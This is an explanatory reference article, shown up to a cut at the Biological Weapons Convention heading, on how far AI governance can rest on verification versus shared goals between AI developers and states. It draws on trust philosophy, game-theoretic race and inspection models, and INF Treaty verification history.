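# How much AI policy can rest on verification and how much on shared goals between developers and states

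## What the two kinds of trust are, and between whom they are needed

AI policy depends largely on promises, and whoever receives a promise has to decide whether to rely on it. The companies that build advanced AI promise governments, and sometimes one another, that they will test their models, report accidents and hold back systems they cannot control. Governments promise companies fair rules and confidentiality. Rival governments discuss what each might agree not to build.

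In a simple case, a company says that it will not train any model above a stated limit of computation. In *training*, software uses vast amounts of data to adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until the model performs well. Training uses *compute*, the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models. A *developer* is any company or other body that trains advanced AI models. *Evaluation* means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. *Deployment* means putting a model to use, for customers or for the developer's own staff. In an *audit*, someone outside the developer examines its claims and practices against a stated standard.

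Arithmetic could give a regulator or a competitor reason to believe the company. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) points out that a chip performs a finite and known number of operations per second. Inspectors can count chips. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and the company has 10,000 chips, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running at full speed for 100 days, the chips perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors who have counted them know that no run of that length in that building can break the limit, whatever the managers intend.

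The regulator could instead believe the company because of what it knows about the managers. Perhaps they have argued for years that models above the limit would be dangerous, have turned down profitable work for that reason, and would suffer along with everyone else if such a model caused a disaster. A regulator convinced of this expects the company to stay under the limit even if nobody checks.

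*Verification-based trust* means relying on a party because others can check its compliance, regardless of its goals. *Goal-alignment trust* means relying on a party because others believe it wants the same outcome. The goals here are those of companies and states. Getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend is a separate problem, also called alignment. *Verification* is any process that gives one party evidence of whether another keeps an agreed rule. The evidence is rarely complete. For example, a company with 10,000 chips may have rented another 10,000 abroad under a different name. *Residual trust* is whatever the other side must still take on faith after every available check. For that remainder, the other side can only rely on a belief about the company's aims or accept the risk.

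### How the pair relates to older distinctions

These are working labels, since scholars of trust have no agreed names for the two kinds. People working on AI policy also don't agree on what trust means. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper based on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, identifies four conflicting worldviews behind the phrase "Trustworthy AI", including one that equates trust with measurement and another that equates it with a social contract.

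The closest established scheme comes from workplace research. In *Developing and Maintaining Trust in Work Relationships*, Lewicki and Bunker (1996) described three stages of trust. Calculus-based trust rests on deterrence and on weighing gains and losses. Knowledge-based trust rests on repeated dealings that make the other party predictable. Identification-based trust rests on shared values and mutual understanding. Goal-alignment trust resembles identification-based trust but requires less, since two companies with opposed values can still both want to avoid the same accident. Verification-based trust is closer to calculus-based trust, because a penalty deters only a party that expects to be caught.

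Knowledge-based trust fits neither label well. Ten years of kept promises are evidence of how a developer behaved under past temptations, but the developer may be most tempted the first time a very valuable model lies just beyond the limit. The scheme describes how relationships between people at work deepen, but companies or states may not go through the same stages.

The political theorist Russell Hardin offered a thinner account of trust, which he called "encapsulated interest". In a passage from his 2002 book, reproduced by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, one person trusts another who values their relationship enough to count the first person's interests among his own. A developer that hopes to sell to a government for decades has this kind of reason to keep its word, even if it does not care about the outcome for its own sake.

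Critics say that what Hardin calls trustworthiness is only reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he enjoys fantasising about them. They can rely on him, but they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why he treats them well. Even if a regulator wants only reliability, a developer's motive matters for predicting what it will do when circumstances change. A developer that behaves well to keep a government contract, for example, no longer has that reason once it loses the contract.

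### Whether checking is a form of trust at all

Many philosophers would not call verification-based trust "trust". On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, trusting someone means accepting being vulnerable to them, and past some threshold more monitoring probably means less trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes someone who trusts a colleague to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car the whole way, and the trust seems to disappear during the drive. The essay *Perhaps it is more important to trust the people* takes the term "assurance" from Toshio and Midori Yamagishi, who distinguished it from trust in 1994. In the essay's version, assurance is reliance on a mechanism that is open to inspection and leaves the other party no room to act differently, while trust begins where such mechanisms end.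 By that standard, only residual trust counts as trust.

Writers on AI policy use "trust" in both senses. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) recommends verification so that the two countries can slow AI development "without having to naively trust one another". In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, an interview from the same year, the host treats trust between rivals as necessary for agreeing on limits, and verification technology as what would make that trust possible. Amodo and the host probably want much the same verification equipment built.

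There are good reasons to use "trust" broadly enough to include confidence based on verification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Paul Faulkner's distinction between predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that the other party will come through, and affective trust, which adds the expectation that they ought to and will do so for that reason. People whose affective trust is misplaced feel betrayed, rather than just disappointed. Verification-based trust is predictive, and a treaty partner mostly needs to predict what the other side will do. In *AI and Trust* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier similarly distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on morals and reputation, from social trust, which rests on laws and security technologies. A passenger can ride with a driver she has never met because a ride-hailing company monitors them both, and Schneier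 counts her confidence as trust.

The two kinds of trust can also coexist within one relationship. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, describe a farmer who leaves vegetables on an unattended roadside stand beside a cash box. He relies on customers to pay, but he locks the box, bolts it to the stand and puts out only a few vegetables. They argue that whether one party trusts another depends on what the other is being trusted to do. A government may accept a developer's word about its hiring plans but want monitoring instruments on site for its training runs. Experiments, rather than definitions, are needed to find out whether those instruments would erode goodwill or help create it.

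### Intent, competence and honesty

"Can we trust them?" combines three questions: whether the party wants the agreed outcome, whether it can deliver it, and whether it is telling the truth. Psychologists have long divided trust along similar lines. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which people judge others by their ability, benevolence and integrity. The paper is about how people trust AI systems, but the models come from research on trust between people. It adds that sincerity has had less attention than integrity and benevolence, which is a reason to ask about honesty separately.

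Brundage and colleagues apply the same three headings to developers. A company can suggest benevolence by publishing ethical principles. It then needs the skills and resources to act on them, and enough transparency and the right incentives to ensure it follows through.

Shared goals are grounds for trusting only a party's intent. The managers in the earlier example might sincerely want to stay under the limit and still exceed it. Their engineers could spread a training run over four data centres, restart it twice after hardware failures and keep separate logs, with nobody adding up the total until the company is well over. If the managers then discover the overrun and keep quiet, because disclosure would bring lawsuits and frighten investors, they still share the regulator's goal, but the regulator can no longer rely on what they say. Conversely, a state may announce that it will build right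 up to a treaty's limit and leave as soon as the terms allow, and its rivals can rely on what it says even though they oppose its goals.

Checks have the opposite strengths. A count of computing operations shows whether a company has exceeded a limit, through malice or confusion, and whether it has filed a false report. The count reveals little about what the company will want next year, when inspections may have ended.

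### Who has to rely on whom

*Developer to developer.* A careful company fears that a competitor will skip tests and release first. Brundage and colleagues ask whether a developer can verify that its competitors will follow best practices instead of cutting corners. Formal models show when this fear alone is enough to defeat a shared wish for caution. Inspection is also risky for the company being checked, since a rival who inspects a training run may learn how to copy it. Competition law is a further obstacle, at least in the United States, where courts have consistently rejected safety as a defence for restraints on competition. In one leading case, engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competing on price made their work unsafe, and they lost. American authorities do accept that some collaboration between competitors benefits consumers, so companies can compare safety practices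 if they are careful about what else they share. The risk of copying and the limits set by competition law both make an outside auditor more attractive than mutual inspection.

*Developer to state.* Governments depend on developers for much of what they know about the most advanced models. They fear that a safety claim is false or too vague to disprove, and that they will be unable to trace the cause of an accident. Developers fear exposing commercial secrets, personal data, or a system that others could misuse. Brundage and colleagues call the developers' concerns justifiable but note that they can also motivate developers to evade scrutiny. They suggest giving independent auditors privileged and secured access. Technology may make it easier to protect sensitive information during such scrutiny. An article in Lawfare describes a pilot by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenMined,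 a non-profit that builds privacy software. The pilot uses confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while a program is processing it. The article argues that the approach is ready for use at scale.

People disagree about how far goal-alignment trust can apply to a company. Schneier thinks it is a category error to treat corporations as friends, because they maximise profit and behave as badly as they can get away with. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows that firms and government bodies have wills in a generous sense, and so can be trusted. Schneier's description seems too simple, since some companies give up revenue for reasons their founders care about. But he is right that trust in a company's goals is fragile. Boards replace chief executives and investors change their minds, so a belief about a company's goals needs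 rechecking far more often than a belief about a friend's.

*State to developer.* A government that demands access promises in return to guard what it learns, hold the developer's competitors to the same rules, and use its access only for the stated purpose. The developer fears leaks, costs that its rivals escape, and a new administration that abandons the arrangement. These promises get less attention than the developer's. Brundage and colleagues open with questions from a user, a regulator, an academic, and a developer worried about its competitors, none of which concerns a government's promises. A developer can at least sue where courts are independent, but elsewhere it has little to rely on except its own reading of what the government wants.

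*State to state.* No outside authority can force a government to keep an arms control agreement. States rely on reciprocity, which Brundage and colleagues say can fail because a government that suspects a rival of secretly building a prohibited technology has a reason to build it too. A government may also hesitate to admit inspectors, who could learn military or commercial secrets. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. The Initiative also wants research into how states that do not otherwise trust each other could build such schemes.

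In practice the four relationships are connected. Where private companies do the training, a state that promises another state to limit training is promising how those companies will behave. It has to be able to check its own developers before it can vouch for them to another state.

### An old question in AI policy

Shared purpose and enforcement were both open questions in AI policy by 2017. That year 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, published a guide to the field by Miles Brundage, then a researcher at the University of Oxford. *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* listed problems that needed an answer, including how to encourage a cooperative spirit among those developing and deploying AI, whether the parties should agree beforehand on what counts as a risky deployment, and which agreements between them would be enforceable.

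*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which Brundage wrote three years later with dozens of co-authors from companies, universities and think tanks, deals with the kind of trust that rests on verification. It grew out of an April 2019 workshop on trust in AI development generally. During the writing, Brundage and colleagues narrowed it to "verifiable claims", which are statements precise enough to be falsifiable and open to evidence and argument. They compared this to air travel, where passengers rely on the norms, laws, technologies and institutions around an aircraft manufacturer rather than on its advertised devotion to safety.

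They sorted the means of checking into three groups. Institutional means include third-party audits, "red team" exercises in which people attack a system to find its flaws, bounties for reporting bias or safety problems, and the sharing of incident reports. Software means include audit trails, which record how a developer built and used a system, and methods for interpreting a model's workings and for training on data without exposing it. Hardware means include chips with built-in security features, precise measurement of the compute a project uses, and computing power for academics, so that people outside industry can test companies' claims. Hardware is particularly useful for treaties because inspectors can count and track chips, whereas code, data and trained models are very easy to copy.

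The same work lists examples of what developers say that show the limits of verification. One is a promise to follow the data protocols they have specified, which an auditor with access could test. The last is a promise to act in a way that aligns with society's interests. Developers who make that promise are asking for goal-alignment trust, and no inspector could certify the promise as it stands.

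Changing what a company stands to gain can close part of the gap. Brundage and colleagues mention benefit corporations and the Windfall Clause, a proposal under which AI companies would commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits. If enough developers made such commitments, each would gain from the others' success and have less reason to race. Outsiders who cannot inspect a company's intentions can still read its charter. Even so, Brundage and colleagues concede in their first footnote that not all important claims can be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

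## What formal models say about when checks are needed

Formal models compare what a developer would gain by breaking a promise with what it would lose if caught. Their firms and states are much simpler than real ones, and their numbers are not forecasts. But the models can help show how far verification and shared goals can substitute for each other, and where neither is enough.

### How detection, penalties and shared goals combine

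A small model, made up for this reference rather than taken from the literature, is enough to start with. A developer has promised to stay under a training limit. If it cheats and nobody notices, it gains *B*. If inspectors catch it, it gains nothing and loses *L*, which could be a fine, a cancelled contract or retaliation by a rival. Cheating does harm *H* to the other side whether or not anyone notices. The developer gives that harm some weight *a*. At *a* = 0 it does not care about the harm at all, and at *a* = 1 it minds the harm as much as if it had suffered it itself. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth

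(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* − *aH*

to the developer. It complies when this comes to zero or less, which means when

*p* ≥ (*B* − *aH*) / (*B* + *L*).

Verification enters the formula through *p*, and goal-alignment through *a*. With *B* = 10 and *H* = 10, the chance of detection has to be at least:

| Loss if inspectors catch the cheat | No weight on the harm (*a* = 0) | Half weight on the harm (*a* = 0.5) |
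|---|---|---|
| *L* = 20 | 33% | 17% |
| *L* = 2 | 83% | 42% |
| *L* = 0 | 100% | 50% |

Shared goals and detection are substitutes here. A developer that gives the harm half weight needs half as much checking as one that ignores it. The formula also shows how much trust is still needed when checks are limited. Suppose the best available inspections would catch only 20% of violations, and *L* is 20. The developer then complies only if *a* is at least 0.4, and a regulator who relies on its compliance is trusting, without verification, that *a* is that high.

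Detection does little to deter cheating without a penalty. When the loss from being caught falls from 20 to 2, inspectors have to catch five in six selfish cheats instead of one in three. The required rate rises if the cheat keeps its gain after being caught, as a developer might if nobody makes it delete the model it trained. The threshold then becomes (*B* − *aH*) / *L*. With *L* = 20, it is 50% for a selfish developer and 25% for one that gives the harm half weight. With *L* = 2, no detection rate is high enough to deter either. An agreement with excellent inspectors but no agreed consequences therefore depends almost entirely on the parties' goals.

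Temptation can also outgrow goodwill. If an unusually valuable model raises *B* to 40 and nothing else changes, the thresholds at *L* = 20 are 67% for the selfish developer and 58% for the other. Half weight on the harm used to halve the checking needed, and now it saves only an eighth. (If the more valuable model would also do more harm, shared goals recover some of their force.)

### Races, and what rivals learn about each other

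The gain from cheating has been fixed so far, but in a race it depends on how close the competitors are. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

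A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity thus measures how little the teams' goals overlap.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can win only by setting its own safety below *s* − *D*. Winning that way gives the rival an expected payoff of just under *s* − *D*. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The rival has no reason to overtake as long as

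*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, or equivalently *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it sets its safety to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams (*D*/*e*), or chooses complete safety if *D*/*e* is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40%. If the teams are exactly level and there is any enmity between them, they take no precautions.

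The surprising part of the paper concerns information. It compares three situations: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Its formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

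A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can expect cutting safety to improve its odds only modestly, and the cut adds risk in every case where the team would have won anyway. Once it knows that a rival is just behind, a small cut decides the race. Knowing only its own capability is also dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble. Publishing every team's capability is therefore sometimes safer than leaving each team to know only its own, as in the right-hand column, where skill counts for little and enmity is lower. Ignorance is safest in both columns, but it is hard to recommend as a policy for companies that test their models daily. With five teams instead of two, the figures in the left-hand column rise to 60%, 67% and 67%.

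Verifying conduct, which here means the safety level, could still help both teams. In the model, they learn about capability, but nobody checks safety. If an inspector could hold both teams to complete safety, their scores would fall by the same amount and the leader would still win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1 and its rival's from 0.3 to 0.5, so both would sign such an agreement. They would also need it enforced, because otherwise the rival could cut its safety to just under 0.7, win, and expect nearly 0.7 instead of 0.5.

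Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements but do not model them. The distinction suggests that an auditor should be able to assure competitors, without revealing how well a developer's model performed, that the developer finished its safety tests. A scheme that published capability scores without checking the safety tests would give rivals the more dangerous information.

### When rivals can respond

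The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once and cannot react to each other, whereas actual developers watch each other for years. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have built two models in which developers can react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to a top speed of 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about profit and share nothing except their exposure to this disaster.

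The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, how fast safety improves (*g*), and how much profit depends on capability. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. The paper expresses the danger of racing as an equivalent constant rate of disaster, which has two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, these are 0.5 and 1. Below the lower cutoff, either firm would do better by racing than by keeping pace with safety, so an agreement to pace fails even if each firm can see everything the other does. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable outcomes. Above the upper cutoff, always racing is no longer stable, because the leader would gain from slowing down even briefly.

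All of this assumes that the firms can see each other's progress. In practice, a developer's internal models are more advanced than its released ones, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag *L* before a rival can see new capability. (This *L* is a length of time, not the loss in the detection model.) A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond.

The speed of detection matters only when the danger is in a middle range. If the danger is low, no agreement to pace holds, however short the lag. If it is high, pacing can hold however long the lag, because racing is unattractive even to a firm that nobody is watching. Within the middle range, checks have to be faster when the danger is lower. With the values above, a discount rate of 3, and a disaster rate that is constant above the threshold, the paper's formulas allow a lag of up to about 0.61 units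 of time if that disaster rate is 0.9, and up to about 0.09 if it is 0.6.

In this model, checks matter most for dangers that are serious but not overwhelming. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. But with any lag, mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. An evaluator makes pacing rational for a firm that expects its rival to pace, but it does not create that expectation.

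This result seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing more about a rival's capability is usually harmful. The difference depends on how many choices a firm has left. A firm with one choice left can use the knowledge only to work out how much safety it must give up to win. If it has many left, its rival knows it will respond to any acceleration, which deters the rival from accelerating. Disclosing capabilities therefore looks helpful early in a long race and more doubtful near the end, when there is no time to respond.

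### Trust as a belief about the other side

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. An entirely self-interested state can be trustworthy in this sense if it prefers mutual restraint to taking advantage. This is a weaker kind of trust than believing that a friendly party shares one's goals, and it is probably closer to what rival governments could hope for.

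Whether a firm should be cautious can depend on how likely it thinks its rival is to be cautious. Suppose it values mutual caution at 10, racing against a cautious rival at 8, mutual racing at 2, and being cautious alone at −4. Compared with racing, caution leaves the firm 2 better off if the rival is cautious and 6 worse off if the rival races. If it thinks the rival will be cautious with probability *q*, it should be cautious when 2*q* ≥ 6(1 − *q*), or when *q* is at least 75%. If racing against a cautious rival were worth 12 instead of 8, racing would be better at every value of *q*. The firm would then be in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

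*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate, and each corresponds to a number in this example. "High trust" is a high *q*. "Shared upside" is a high value for mutual caution, and "shared downside" is a low value for mutual racing. "Low exposure" means losing little by being cautious alone, and "low advantage" means gaining little by racing against a cautious rival. If a cautious firm could catch up quickly, raising the value of caution alone from −4 to 0, it would need to be only 50% confident that its rival would also be cautious, instead of 75%.

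The list is more useful for policy than a general call for trust because different measures change different numbers. Penalties for detected violations reduce the advantage of racing and can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which trust helps. Evidence about a rival's intentions raises *q*. Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do. This takes little effort, but it works only where the belief is in fact mistaken.

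Whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma assumption, which it treats as the central tenet of those who favour racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). It argues that racing means giving up some safety for speed, that the prize may be smaller than enthusiasts expect, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If the argument is right, governments have more to gain from reassuring each other than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. But a government acts on the payoffs it believes in, so the argument does not help much against a rival that has not accepted it.

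#### How a party can show its preferences

Any party can say it has good intentions, including one that plans to cheat. Kydd's answer is the *costly signal*, an action that a trustworthy party would take but an untrustworthy one would not, because it would lose too much. He applied the idea to Soviet concessions at the end of the Cold War. The better signals involve giving up something that only a cheat would miss. Spending money alone may not work, because a cheat who expects to profit from being believed has reason to spend just as much.

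Accepting inspection can be a signal of this kind. Any developer that admits an auditor loses some privacy and staff time, but one that intends to break its promise also loses the chance to do so secretly. Willingness to be checked is therefore evidence about a developer's goals as well as its compliance. Refusal is weaker evidence of bad intent, since an honest developer may have trade secrets to protect.

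#### Faster checks do not always help

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the two economists' other model, combines beliefs and detection. Two firms each advance a technology until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. The risk of disaster comes from advancing the technology, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped. Each firm believes its rival may be a type that never stops, and trust is the probability it assigns to the rival being rational. When a firm stops, its rival learns of it after a random delay.

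The firms can stop together at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it hears. Faster news makes going first safer, but it also makes breaking an agreement to stop together less risky, because a firm can wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

In the paper's worked case, two firms each give odds of 0.09 (a probability of about 8%) that the other is rational. If news takes longer than about 2.3 units of time on average, stopping together immediately is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If it takes less than that, it is again possible for the firms to stop. Partial progress on verification can therefore remove one way to cooperate before further progress opens another.

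Trust and transparency cannot fully replace each other. If news travels too slowly, no amount of trust makes it worthwhile to stop first, and in the same worked case even instant news does not help if trust is below about 5%. These percentages are so low because the paper's example makes a safe future worth far more than a race, and they are not estimates for real firms. The danger of moderately fast checks also depends on stopping being irreversible, because a developer that can resume training gives up much less by pausing before it has proof.

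*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also considers players who wait for the other side. It pairs an experiment with an evolutionary model in which some players always develop safely, some never do, and others choose based on their opponent's behaviour. Competition can favour conditional unsafe behaviour, and the paper concludes that opponents' behaviour and fear of falling behind lead to unsafe development, rather than appetite for risk alone.

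### When inspection is itself a threat

The models so far assume that inspection takes nothing from the inspected party except the chance to cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) drops that assumption. In its model, one state may secretly arm, and another can watch it, bargain with it, or take a costly action such as an attack or a build-up of its own. The first state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring. Openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also reveal where to strike or which forces are weak.

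A deal has to meet two conditions. First, monitoring must detect cheating often enough that the arming state would rather comply and keep its reward. The faster a secret programme could succeed, the higher the chance of detection must be. Suppose a programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, costs 0.5 per period and would be worth 40 if it succeeded, while the other side can offer a reward worth at most 5. Without discounting, the paper's formula requires a 67% chance of detection per period. If the chance of success falls to 5%, the required chance of detection falls to 26%. Second, monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would prefer to exploit what it has learned. No deal is possible if the monitoring needed to meet the first condition would reveal more than the second allows.

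Inspection also requires trust from the inspected state, which has to rely on the inspector not to misuse its access and may have no way to check this. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several negotiations, including Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors after the Gulf War. They also show that without the trade-off between transparency and security, a deal would always be available, however great the temptation to cheat, and monitoring would never need to be perfect. On their account, distrust of the other side's goals cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare.

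Their paper gives some guidance on when the trade-off is severe. Inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear material at a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. Checking a ban on turning that material into weapons might mean visiting many military bases. Large AI data centres, like the plants, are few and conspicuous, but inspecting them is otherwise closer to inspecting the bases. Permitted commercial work looks much like a forbidden training run, and the same building may hold customers' data and trained models worth stealing. Tools that let an inspector confirm a single fact without revealing anything else would ease the trade-off.

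The trade-off also depends on the state being inspected. A country with a free press and civilian-owned facilities has fewer secrets for inspectors to discover by accident than one whose army runs the relevant sites. Two rivals may therefore judge the same inspection very differently even if both are bargaining in good faith.

### Deterrence as a way around trust

States that neither trust nor inspect each other can still make threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterring rivals in AI this way, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and called it "mutual assured AI malfunction". Fudenberg and Koh group it with a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, and describe both as ways to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres.

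In the detection model, such a threat raises *L* and can also remove *B*, because a destroyed data centre cannot train models. The threat requires no goodwill or inspectors, but a state still has to recognise a forbidden project before it succeeds, and be confident enough of what it has seen to risk a conflict. Deterrence therefore still depends on verification, done through intelligence work instead of cooperative inspection.

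The work of Coe and Vaynman suggests two difficulties with threatening sabotage. First, if satellites and spies can observe a rival well enough to time the sabotage, they can probably observe it well enough to support an agreement without inspectors, which would spare both sides a conflict. Second, a threat against data centres makes it more dangerous to reveal where they are. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to disperse or bury its computing power and to refuse inspections, all of which make detection harder.

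Deterrence also has a credibility problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, if one firm breaks an agreement to pace, the other punishes it by racing. At intermediate danger, racing is in the second firm's own interest once the agreement has collapsed, so the threat is credible. It is less clear that a state would benefit from carrying out a threat to attack another nuclear power's infrastructure, and a rival that doubts the threat will treat *L* as small. Deterrence may work better as a backstop to an agreement than as a substitute for one, because with an agreed limit both sides at least know what would trigger a response.

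### What the assumptions leave out

In these models, every violation is deliberate, so they leave out the value of checks that catch honest mistakes. Under the detection formula, for example, a developer that gives full weight to the harm needs no checking when *B* and *H* are equal.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring can miss cheating but never reports cheating that did not happen. Suppose that 5 developers in 100 cheat, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest developers. The test would produce 4 correct alarms and nearly 5 false ones. A government that knows most alarms are false will hesitate to punish anyone, which reduces the expected loss that was supposed to deter cheating.

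Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is, but real developers disagree widely. Under the cutoffs above, a firm that puts the rate of disaster at 0.3 would race, while one that puts it at 0.9 would pace if it could count on its rival to do the same, even if both wanted the same future. Inspecting their data centres would not settle the disagreement, though shared evidence about the danger might.

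The models treat a company or a state as a single actor with settled preferences. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), considers governments whose preferences may change. According to New Books Network's summary, uncertainty caused by leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. A state that is no longer sure what its rival will want next year has a new reason to ask for checks that work whatever the rival wants.

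## What arms control treaties show about checking and good faith

For decades, states have agreed to limit weapons, sometimes with inspectors at weapons factories and sometimes with no means of verification. Two common lessons from this history are hard to reconcile. One is that rivals will not agree to limits until they can verify them, and the other is that they will not accept verification until they have the political will to agree.

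### The INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" when he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written during the negotiations, cited a survey in which 65% of American respondents did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word.

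Each side first declared the number, locations, dimensions and weights of its banned missiles and launchers. Inspectors then checked these lists at the declared sites. They recorded 7,681 items in this first round, according to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Other teams watched crews destroy the missiles. By the end of May 1991, the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

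The hardest problem was a factory at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals. The factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the longer-range SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the same history, describes the solution. Up to 30 American inspectors could watch the gates around the clock for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. When a railcar large enough to hold an SS-20 came out, they could weigh it, measure it and scan the missile inside. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres long on an SS-25. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a missile and look inside its open canister.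 Soviet inspectors had a similar post outside a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

This arrangement let inspectors check whether SS-20s were leaving Votkinsk while revealing little about how the Soviets built SS-25s, which eased the trade-off between transparency and security. It also put officers from both sides in daily contact. Former inspectors told The Moscow Times (2012) about lasting friendships, and some of the Americans married local interpreters. These memories come from people who enjoyed the work, so they are weak evidence that inspection creates goodwill between governments, but they do suggest that inspection need not destroy it.

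Much still depended on good faith or intelligence work. Inspectors visited only declared sites. To search for hidden missiles, each country relied on *national technical means*, its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it could use to check the treaty without the other side's help. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that both countries could reuse the warheads on other weapons. West Germany and several Warsaw Pact countries destroyed their own shorter-range missiles, but *Implementing the INF-Treaty* says they did so outside the treaty's verification system.

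Critics of the INF Treaty doubted at the time that inspectors would solve the main problem. The 1988 Los Angeles Times article *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* called inspection oversold and argued that it was in the treaty for political reasons. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* objected that the treaty would contain no penalties, so catching a cheat might change nothing.

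The objection about penalties looks stronger in hindsight. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. The treaty's inspection period had ended in 2001, and the accusation rested on American intelligence. American officials later said that Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some other types of missile, and then at short range from a mobile one. Russia denied any violation and accused the United States of violations too, including missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed the 9M729's canister and launcher, but American officials stayed away because looking at a canister could not show how far the missile flew. The United States withdrew from the treaty that August. In August 2025 Russia dropped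 its announced moratorium on deploying such missiles.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate in this case because it uncovered the missile. But the two governments spent five years arguing about the evidence, and Russia kept the missile.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

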